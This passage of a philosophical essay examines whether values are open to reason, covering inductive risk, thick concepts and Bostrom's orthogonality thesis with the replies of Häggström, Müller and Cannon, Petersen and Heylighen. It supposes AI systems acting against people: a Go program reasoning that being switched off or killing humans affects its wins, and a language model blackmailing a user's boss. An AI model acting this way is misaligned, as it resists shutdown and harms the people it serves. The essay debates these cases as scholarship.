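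Moral reasoning could justify people's beliefs even if it didn't lead them to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* distinguishes doubts about whether anyone has moral knowledge from doubts about whether anyone's moral beliefs are justified, because a justified belief can still be false. Both engineers might reach reflective equilibrium and be justified in their beliefs about the dam. But if those beliefs still contradict each other, at most one engineer knows what the government should do, and neither can tell which one from the coherence of their own views.

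## Whether inference itself depends on values

The doubts about moral knowledge all relied on a contrast between judgements about the dam and beliefs about the leak, which alarms can correct. Some philosophers reject this contrast. They argue that people need value judgements even to find a leak, so if values are beyond the reach of reason, science is too.

### What we ought to believe

After three alarms, an engineer ought to believe that the wall is probably leaking, even if he built it and hates the idea. Moral claims are similar, because they tell people what they ought to do whatever they want. In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo used this similarity to defend moral realism:

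1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about which beliefs are justified or reasonable.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends moral facts by claiming that facts hardly anyone doubts have the same supposed faults. If Mackie's objective values are queer because they give people reasons regardless of their desires, reasons for belief are queer too. Suppose a woman wants always to believe the worst of you, and she sees you rescue children from a fire. Her desire doesn't make it reasonable to doubt your courage. Someone who denies that there are epistemic facts has to say there is no reason to believe anything, including error theory.

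Many error theorists reply that epistemic norms are only claims about what serves the aim of true belief. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, a survey by Christopher Cowie, connects this reply with W. V. Quine's description of the theory of knowledge as the technology of truth-seeking. On this view, "you ought to believe that the wall leaks" is like "you ought to move your queen", which is good advice for winning at chess but doesn't oblige anyone to play.

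James Lenman illustrated a similar idea in a review of Cuneo's book. He imagined some highly intelligent cows finding an accurate book about catching fish. They admire the research, but they eat grass, so the book gives them no reason to do anything. Then some intelligent seals find it, and the same facts matter a great deal to them. Lenman thinks facts about evidence matter to us in this way because we all want to get things right. Calling one thing evidence for another often just means that it raises the other's probability, which seems to be a plain description.

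Cowie turned the reply into a dilemma in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015). A station board shows that a train leaves at 8.25, which makes it more probable that it does. Either a reason to believe this is something more than the rise in probability, or it isn't. If it is something more, an error theorist who already denies that torture is wrong will hardly mind denying that there are reasons to believe in the 8.25. If it isn't, reasons for belief are just facts about probability and are not queer at all, whereas Cowie thinks no such reduction is available for moral reasons. (A naturalist like Railton would disagree.)

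Critics of this reply doubt that we can explain reasons for belief so easily. Jonas Olson, who defends an error theory about morality, argued in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) that epistemic claims are only about whether beliefs perform their function. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, answers that Olson's own case against reducing moral claims applies to epistemic claims as well. We still say that a liar shouldn't have lied when he tells us he doesn't care about morality, just as we still say that somebody ought to believe the theory of evolution when she tells us she doesn't care about evidence. Michael Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, adds that "I have evidence for this, but no reason to believe it" sounds absurd, much like "it is raining, but I don't believe it".

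Even advice about how to achieve an aim may depend on more than people's aims. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) describes a student who wants to pass a logic exam but also wants to watch television. Her wish to pass counts in favour of reading the logic book, however much she would rather watch television, and this relation of counting in favour is not itself one of her wishes. An error theorist can deny that any such relation exists and say only that reading would make her more likely to pass. On that view, a student who wants only to pass and throws the book away has lowered her chances but made no mistake in her reasoning.

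Probability may depend on norms too. Cowie's survey considers the proposal that a belief is reasonable if it is likely to be true given the person's background information. We then have to decide how likely it must be, what information should count, and whose probabilities to use. Deciding whose probabilities to use again involves choosing a prior, and calling a coherent prior unreasonable seems to be the kind of epistemic judgement the proposal was meant to explain.

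Cowie had earlier suggested that we could accept reasons for belief despite their queerness, because denying them is self-defeating, and still reject moral reasons. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* compares this to the case of Alice, who doesn't believe in ghosts or ghouls because she thinks spooky things don't exist. If science then convinces her that ghosts exist, she can still doubt that ghouls do, but no longer just because they would be spooky.

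Cuneo's argument therefore makes it hard to reject moral facts merely because they would give people reasons regardless of their desires. It is less effective against step 1. Someone who denied every epistemic fact could still say that the wall leaks, that leaking walls set off more alarms, and that a credence of 0.88 in the leak is more accurate than one of 0.1, but not that anyone *ought* to have the more accurate credence or accept the four-step argument. Streumer accepts an error theory of this general kind and argues that nobody can believe it. An expressivist can avoid the choice by saying that "you ought to believe it" and "you ought to do it" both express attitudes. Lenman thinks Cuneo has not ruled out this option.

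### How bad a mistake would be

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People often argue instead that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study and have the usual human prejudices. Rudner thought this argument was weak, since the choice of a problem comes before the research and prejudice only spoils it.

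Suppose a safety inspector has a credence of 0.98 that a dam's wall is sound. If she accepts that it is sound, the reservoir stays full; otherwise, the government drains it. Draining the reservoir when the wall is sound would waste electricity, which we count as a loss of 10. Leaving it full when the wall is unsound would cause a flood, with a loss of 1,000 if there is a city below and 100 if there is only farmland.

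| Below the dam | Expected loss if the reservoir stays full | Expected loss if the government drains it | Credence needed to accept that the wall is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 | 0.990 |
| Farmland | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 | 0.909 |

The last column shows the credence at which both choices have the same expected loss, which is the loss from a flood divided by the sum of the two losses. With the same evidence and credence, the inspector should accept that the wall is sound if it stands above farmland, but not if it stands above a city. She cannot learn from the evidence about the wall how to weigh drowned people against lost electricity.

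Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. The same batch of polio vaccine might be given to children or to pet monkeys, and a doctor needs to be surer than a vet that it contains no live virus. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave each user to supply the values. The inspector would report a probability of 0.98, and the government would decide how bad a flood would be.

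Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, so she has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept this hypothesis either. He seems right in principle, because having a credence in something doesn't require accepting a further claim about the credence. But Jeffrey also admitted that his view looks little like real science, where physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

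The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh errors well before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she points out that for any given test, we can reduce false alarms only by missing more real cases. For example, suppose that seepage averages 10 litres a minute at sound walls and 14 at leaking ones, and that readings for each kind of wall follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

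| Reading at which the test reports a leak | Sound walls wrongly reported | Leaking walls missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 litres or more | 50% | 2% |
| 12 litres or more | 16% | 16% |
| 14 litres or more | 2% | 50% |

Only a better test would reduce both errors at once. Someone has to choose the level, and the choice depends on whether an unnecessary repair is worse than an undetected leak.

Jeffrey could ask the inspector to report the reading rather than just whether it passed the test. But recording an observation can also require a judgement. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats the toxic chemical dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting the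 doubtful slides as cancer risks unnecessary regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a dangerous chemical. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine weakened its water standards as a result. Similarly, an inspector who sees a damp patch on the wall has to record it as "seepage" or "condensation" before anyone can use it in a calculation.

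She could write "probably condensation" and let others take the uncertainty into account. Douglas repeats Rudner's point that this estimate might also be wrong. She says that, as far as she knows, his critics never addressed it, although Jeffrey did so briefly. Her better objection is practical. Researchers who study causes of death often depend on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are, so the researchers can't carry the error rate through their calculations.

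People who study risk still disagree about this. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that Douglas's side treats all inference as a choice between accepting and rejecting hypotheses. He thinks risk assessors should weigh evidence and choose models solely to match reality, and bring in values openly later, when deciding what to do. In reply, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, say that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. MacGillivray's rule seems sensible where analysts can follow it, but they sometimes can't, as the doubtful slides show.

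Douglas limits what values may do. They can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they are not evidence. Dreading a flood gives the inspector a good reason to test the wall again, but it doesn't make the wall any more likely to be weak. Douglas also accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is". So Rudner's argument, as Douglas develops it, shows that values influence which factual claims scientists make, but not that they influence whether those claims are true.

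### Simplicity and scope

Values may also affect how scientists choose between theories that fit the evidence about equally well. In a 1977 essay, Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). He called them values because scientists who share all five can still disagree about which theory is better.

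Kuhn's main example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred system. Copernicus's system was at first no more accurate, and predicting a planet's position with it took about as much calculation. It was simpler only in that it needed fewer circles to explain roughly how the planets move. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall by placing the earth at the centre of the universe. An astronomer could reasonably have preferred either system, depending on what he meant by "simple" and how much he cared about simplicity compared with consistency.

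Some of these features are clearly connected with truth. A theory that contradicts itself can't be true, and one that makes inaccurate predictions is at least partly wrong. But wide scope doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. A theory with wider scope makes more claims, so it can't be more probable than any part of it, just as "both dams are sound" can't be more probable than "this dam is sound". Scientists want wide scope because it lets a theory explain more. It also allows more kinds of evidence to support the theory.

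Simplicity is harder to classify. Sometimes we prefer a simple hypothesis because of something we already know. An engineer who plots the seepage under a wall against the water pressure may draw a straight line, because water usually flows through packed ground in proportion to the pressure. If she knew that the ground cracks under high pressure, she would draw a curve. Statistics also gives us a reason to avoid complicated curves. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as readings can pass through every reading, including the faulty ones, and will usually predict the next reading badly. But these reasons rely on what we have learned from earlier inferences, or on the future being like the past, so they don't explain why we were right to expect green emeralds and not grue ones.

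Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that standards for judging theories, such as simplicity and coherence, are values just as kindness is, although they serve a different concern. Borrowing a point from Roderick Firth, he argues that we can't check how often the simpler theory turns out to be true without using the same standards to decide which theories are true. He agrees that these standards have given us better predictions than trusting preachers or a political party would have, but says we believe this because of records that we judge by those very standards. He still thinks this circular justification is enough for most of us.

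Observation limits these values in a way that has no obvious parallel in the dispute about the dam, where no measurement could show the engineer that he cares too much about fish. Astronomers long thought that circles were the right shape for orbits, but Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it disagreed with the best observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. The mismatch still did not force him to choose an ellipse. He could have kept adding circles until they fitted the observations, and the ellipse was the better choice partly because it was simpler.

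If a standard is a mere preference whenever we can't justify it without relying on it, then "prefer the simpler theory" is a mere preference too. A defender of the four-step argument who rejects that conclusion needs another reason to call moral standards preferences. But Putnam's comparison doesn't show that moral standards lead to truth, and an engineer who accepts all five of Kuhn's values can still support or oppose the dam.

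### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick, because we use them to describe and evaluate at once. A historian can use "cruel" to explain how a king provoked a rebellion, and a parent can use it to criticise a teacher. Putnam notes that a parent who calls a teacher very cruel can't simply add "and a very good teacher" without further explanation. Words like "good" and "wrong" are thin, since we learn very little about an act from hearing that it was wrong.

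Defenders of a strict division between facts and values usually try to split a thick word, such as "cruel", into a neutral description and an attitude. Putnam reports that R. M. Hare suggested that to call an act cruel is roughly to say that it causes deep suffering and to condemn it. Putnam replies that this gets the description wrong. Before anaesthetics, every operation caused great pain, but surgeons were not usually cruel. And someone who leads a gifted young person into a dissolute life, to stop them from ever using their talent, may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thinks nobody can say which acts are cruel without using "cruel" or a synonym. He also thinks a person can learn the word only if she has at some point shared the moral outlook behind it, and can use it well only if she can still adopt that outlook, at least in imagination.

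Hare had a better case with "rude". A boy spits in a classmate's face, and the classmate hits him. The teacher says that spitting was rude, and the boy who threw the punch later grins and agrees. Hare thought this showed that someone can accept the description without accepting the criticism. Putnam replies that the boy may only mean that some other consideration outweighs the rudeness. People see a point in saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not in saying that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

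Putnam's claim that we can't separate a word's descriptive and evaluative parts is stronger than his examples support. Few people could define "chair" without using the word or a synonym, but that doesn't make "chair" evaluative. And an atheist can learn to predict which remarks believers will call blasphemous, including remarks nobody has made before, without thinking the remarks are wrong. Putnam could reply that the atheist is adopting the believers' outlook in imagination. But imagining an outlook is not the same as accepting it, so the atheist seems to have the description without the condemnation.

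How easily a word's description can be separated from its evaluation probably varies from word to word. Lenman's seals might have a word that praises skilful fishing, and the cows could apply it just as accurately by counting fish. We can't identify cruelty by a similar count. If we didn't mind what cruel people do, we would have little reason to group these acts together, and we might not notice that they have anything in common. This shows that values shape which features of the world we have words for, but it doesn't follow that people who agree on the description must agree on the evaluation. The engineers might agree on how much warning the families had, how far they had to move and what the government paid them, and still disagree about whether the government was callous. If "callous" always implies criticism, an engineer who sees nothing to criticise can decline to use it, as Searle's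 opponents could with "promised".

### Which abilities count as intelligence

"Intelligent" may be a thick word too. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that it is, and that anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. They look mainly at definitions of artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of task:

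- OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months.
- Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.
- A framework by Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks but includes abilities that people value for reasons other than money.

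A program that trades shares very well might pass the second test and fail the third. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see nothing wrong with making such choices, but they object that people often present them as technical questions, when they are also about what sort of technology is worth building and who should decide.

This seems right about the choice of definition, but once people have chosen one, whether a machine satisfies it is a factual question. Insurers and ecologists may define "flood" differently because they care about different things, but their definitions don't change the height of the river. The choice matters more for what people conclude from the four-step argument, which is only about skill at inference and planning.

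### A difference of role

Putnam accepts a distinction between facts and values but rejects a dichotomy, which would put every judgement on one side or the other. He thinks an ordinary distinction can be useful without applying everywhere. He compares the fact/value dichotomy with the division between facts and conventions. Quine rejected that division for science as a whole, describing our beliefs as a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention". The economist Vivian Walsh added that the fabric might also be red with values.

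If they are right, descriptive claims and value judgements differ in degree. "The reading was 14 litres a minute" contains very little evaluation, "the wall is safe" contains more, and "the government was callous" contains a great deal. This is a good description of how people talk, and it counts against any version of the four-step argument that assumes we can sort every sentence as either a descriptive claim or a value judgement.

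But a difference of degree doesn't explain why the inspector's dread of a flood isn't evidence of a leak. "The wall is safe" combines an estimate of how likely the wall is to burst with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A new reading can correct the estimate, but it can't by itself determine how much risk she should accept. Her values properly affect how many readings she takes and how sure she needs to be, while the readings affect what she should conclude. None of the four arguments removes this difference between the roles of values and evidence, and Douglas explicitly relies on it.

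The claim that descriptions and value judgements differ in kind, so that only descriptions can be objectively true, would need a separate argument. Putnam points out that mathematical statements can be correct or incorrect even if they don't describe any objects that affect us, so a judgement needn't describe the world to be true. Value judgements could therefore be true, though this doesn't show that any are. We can still accept Step 1's claim that evidence corrects beliefs about the wall, as long as we don't assume that the inspector could do her job without values. She needs them to choose a test, to decide what to do with a doubtful reading, and to judge when she has enough evidence to tell the city that the wall is safe.

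## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

An inspector who gets better at inference will choose better tests and judge the wall more accurately. According to step 4, better inference won't correct her view of how much electricity a city should give up for safety. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known modern claim of this kind, and most objections to it also apply to step 4.

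### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that an agent at "more or less any" level of intelligence could want almost anything for its own sake. The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination may not be easy to build.

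Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning, and he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that being rational also requires having sensible ends. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on other days he would rather arrange to be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild ache on Wednesday, and he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and claims only that the man could still predict and plan faultlessly.

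This is less obvious than it looks. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and outwit a future self who will remember the plan. Petersen thinks Hortense is changing her final goals twice a week. Bostrom himself counts this as bad planning, because agents are more likely to achieve a goal if they keep it. Street also described a coherent version, in which the man still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. He is avoiding distress, like everybody else, so his preference is no longer strange.

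Future-Tuesday indifference is therefore a doubtful example of perfect planning combined with a bizarre goal. But the thesis doesn't depend on this example, because Hortense's trouble comes from wanting different things on different days, and a machine could want only to count grains of sand without that ever changing.

If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, then a very intelligent agent could not acquire new goals merely by acquiring moral beliefs. Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

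1. Moral beliefs can motivate an agent, but it also has some other desire that is strong enough to override them.
2. Certain moral beliefs would motivate any agent that had them, but an agent can be as intelligent as we like without acquiring them.
3. Somebody could build a very capable system with nothing in it that resembles human beliefs or desires, and could direct it towards any goal.

The second possibility makes the thesis compatible with objective moral facts, even ones that motivate everyone who fully understands them. So the thesis neither needs step 3 nor supports it. It supports step 4 only if "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrow meaning.

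### Finding moral truths and acting on them

A moral realist might argue that better reasoners discover more truths in every subject, so they will discover moral truths and act on them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this requires three things. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". For example, if the first claim is 60 per cent likely, the second is 50 per cent likely given the first, and the third is 40 per cent likely given the other two, then the combination is only 12 per cent likely.

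The third claim is probably the weakest, as the case of the depressed refugee worker suggests. But we need it only to refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals. Step 4 is about correcting values. If values are moral beliefs, the first two claims are enough to refute Step 4, because an intelligent agent could discover that its moral beliefs were false and correct them, even if it went on behaving as before.

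Even an agent that acted on the moral truth might not have values that people would welcome. Häggström recounts that Bostrom later considered the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure, is objectively true. A perfectly moral machine would then rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way for people and convert only the matter outside it.

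Other positions lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, suggests thinking of an agent's goals as following a path as the agent reflects on them. The path could end at almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always ends at the goal morality requires if the Tall Order is true. It might instead end at one of a handful of goals, depending on where the agent started. Reflection would then remove many bad goals without guaranteeing a good one.

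### Whether intelligence includes reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" has two meanings in a common argument about the dangers of AI. People who make the argument mean general intelligence like our own when they predict that machines will far surpass us, but only instrumental reasoning when they say that such machines could have any goal. Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point and let the child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up. In the same way, they argue, a person who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up.

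Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such machines suppose it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the program could consider this thought and reject it. Intelligence helps an agent to avoid false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, as well as to reach true ones. For a program that cares only about Go, he says, "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" means that killing them leads to fewer wins, which is false if the number of wins stays the same.

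He gives a similar account of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. An exception would arise if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did. The first machine would then give up its final goal, but only because doing so would result in more paperclips.

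The point about paperclips is better than the point about Go. A program that understood English would know that "bad" doesn't mean "leads to fewer wins at Go". It could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, so its moral beliefs would be right but its goals would be terrible. Häggström recognises that he assumes a form of subjectivism, and that his defence of stable goals is partly circular if the Tall Order is true.

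Müller and Cannon say that a defender of the thesis could avoid their objection by holding either that no goal is better than any other or that a machine might see what is right without wanting to do it. They criticise people who warn about AI for neither stating nor defending the first assumption, and they question whether the second is possible. But the second is a familiar view, since externalists about moral motivation already accept it about human beings.

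Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". But people do reflect on their goals, and it is hard to say what guides this reflection. If someone changes a goal because it conflicts with a deeper one, the first goal wasn't final, but if they change it for no deeper reason, the change seems arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and tries to resolve it.

### Learning a complicated goal

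Petersen begins by noting that even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count. It also leaves open whether clips count if they are too small to hold paper, or if nobody could ever use them because all the people and paper have gone into making more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

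People seem to do this too. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we could say that he has a new final goal, or that he has found a better way to the happiness he always wanted. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions. On his view, we make a vague goal more definite by looking for the version that fits best with our beliefs and other aims. Coherence can guide this process without being an additional goal.

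Petersen then argues that coherence could lead a machine to ethics. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its own future selves. But people can copy and alter software, so a machine has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its own past and its designers. To learn what its goal is, it would therefore consider what its designers wanted, which was presumably *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in similar ways, so the machine would end up looking for a set of aims that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

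He estimates a chance of about 30 per cent that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. His argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to program exactly, such as producing objects of one precise shape and alloy.

The later steps are hard to accept. There is no sharp line between close relatives and distant ones, but people can care more about the close ones without contradicting themselves. A machine could likewise give less weight to people less closely connected to it. Learning what somebody wanted is also different from wanting it, since a biographer can understand Caligula's desires without sharing them.

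The earlier part of the argument is more convincing, and it matters for step 4. An engineer who wants "to protect the valley" may not have decided whether she means the river, the families or both. Thinking about cases could show her that one version of the goal fits the rest of what she cares about much better than another. Reasoning would then have improved her values, even if there is no objective truth about the value of valleys.

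### Knowing what is relevant

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence can't work without values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and outside chess the possibilities are unlimited. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant.

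According to Heylighen, values help animals respond to what matters for their survival. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and the crack of a twig makes it stop eating and look for a predator. Perception and valuation evolved together, so he thinks it is a mistake to picture an intelligence that builds a neutral model of the world before consulting its goals. He adds that having one overriding goal would make an agent less intelligent. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for rust, termites, earthquakes and endless other things.

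This is a good argument that a mind needs some standard of relevance, but not that it needs a moral one. Chess programs don't examine every possible game either. They estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win and look further along the best lines. A paperclip machine could likewise attend to whatever tends to produce paperclips, and it would only have to foresee enough obstacles to succeed. Häggström's human example of single-mindedness is a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose. The addict's life may be narrow, but he can still recognise what will help him get the money.

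Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models, which learn to continue text that people have written. He argues that they absorb people's values along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. In his view, a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. But the values a model absorbs don't rule out every harmful plan. He admits that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, unless its developers train it not to.

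### Possible minds and likely minds

Heylighen's claim about language models is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for often moving from this thesis to much stronger claims.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| High intelligence could go with almost any goal | A proof or a law of nature that rules out many combinations |
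| There is a substantial chance that very intelligent machines will have goals that harm people | Evidence about how people build such machines and how they turn out |
| Knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals | A clear correlation between intelligence and goals |

Height and weight illustrate the difference between the first and last claims. A tall person can be almost any weight, but tall people are usually heavier. Intelligence and good values could be related in the same way. The name of the thesis makes the two claims easy to confuse, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

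Myers and Everett argue in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that because greater intelligence would not *necessarily* make a machine more moral, it can't reduce the danger by itself. This doesn't follow, because if more intelligent machines usually had better values, greater intelligence would reduce the danger on average, even with some terrible exceptions.

The essay lists several reasons why greater intelligence and better values might be correlated. Nearly everyone who builds AI wants it to have goals that people can live with. It might be impossible to understand social behaviour well without acquiring some social feeling. The easiest way to build an intelligent machine might also be to imitate evolved brains. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values, which is also a claim about likelihood.

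A correlation between intelligence and good values wouldn't by itself refute step 4. Intelligent machines might have good values only because their makers gave them those values, in which case their intelligence would not have corrected anything.

### Intelligence and moral judgement in people

Psychologists have often measured moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test. People read a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his wife, and rate how much various considerations matter. They score higher if they favour general principles over self-interest or obedience. Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder (2005), in *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students*, compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students and found that the gifted group had more advanced moral judgement.

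Gifted adolescents may do well on tests of moral reasoning largely because of their verbal ability. Sanders (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, concluded that verbal ability accounted for their high scores on one such test. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, review research going back to 1941 and find contradictory results and many weak samples. Researchers often treated membership of a programme for gifted children as a measure of intelligence. In one early study, older children of average intelligence did better on two of four measures than younger children of high intelligence, which suggests that experience also matters.

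Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, tried to avoid these problems. They gave 129 German children aged six to eight a non-verbal intelligence test and told them four stories, about stealing sweets, refusing to share, hiding another child's property and picking on someone. Every child said that every act was wrong. The children then said how they would feel if they had done each act, and why. Intelligence correlated at 0.04 with moral motivation and at −0.03 with feelings such as guilt. With a sample of this size, the result for moral motivation is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.14 and 0.21, so there may still be a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

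Studies of adults don't show that values simply improve with intelligence either. In three studies of moral dilemmas, reported in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found that more intelligent participants were no more or less likely to favour sacrificing one person to save several. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, tested 1,320 people across two studies. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* reports that those with higher cognitive ability gave less weight to all six moral values on a standard questionnaire, including care, equality, loyalty and respect for authority. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* notes that the research relied on self-reports and can't show what caused the difference.

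We can't judge from these results whether intelligence makes values better unless we already know which values are better. The Defining Issues Test gives higher scores for principled reasoning than for obedience because its designers thought principled reasoning was more mature. A traditionalist might conclude from Zakharin and Bates's results that intelligence corrupts people, while a critic of traditional morality might see the lower scores for authority as progress, but not the lower scores for care.

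People are also a narrow sample of possible minds. Bostrom points out that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would have looked almost identical. If intelligence and values vary fairly independently among people, it is a little more plausible that they could do so in other minds, but this is weak evidence about a mind as different from ours as a machine whose goal is to count sand.

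### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

Beißert and Hasselhorn's results also show how much moral knowledge and motivation can differ in ordinary children. All of them said that hiding someone's property was wrong, but about a quarter said they would feel good if they had done it.

Psychopathy might be a more extreme case. Psychopathic people tend to be callous, manipulative and without remorse, and researchers used to think they couldn't tell moral rules from mere conventions. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to sort acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them from acts that are wrong only because of a rule. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but intelligence explained some of the differences in their performance. In 2018, Julia Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a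 correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and unusual decisions in moral dilemmas, and of 0.10 between psychopathy and poorer moral reasoning. Both correlations are very small for a condition that people associate with extreme wrongdoing.

So psychopathic people seem to know roughly what other people know about right and wrong. Internalists can again reply that such people know only what others *call* wrong, and these tests can't rule that out. But the intelligence that helped the prisoners classify wrongs correctly evidently didn't make them care.

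Early brain damage can have a different effect. Fair and Fasko describe research on people whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never learned moral rules or social conventions. They stole from shops and behaved with sexual aggression, and punishment did not change their behaviour. Such cases are rare, but they fit the second of Bostrom's possibilities, that an intelligent agent could lack an ability it needs to acquire moral beliefs.

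### What language models show

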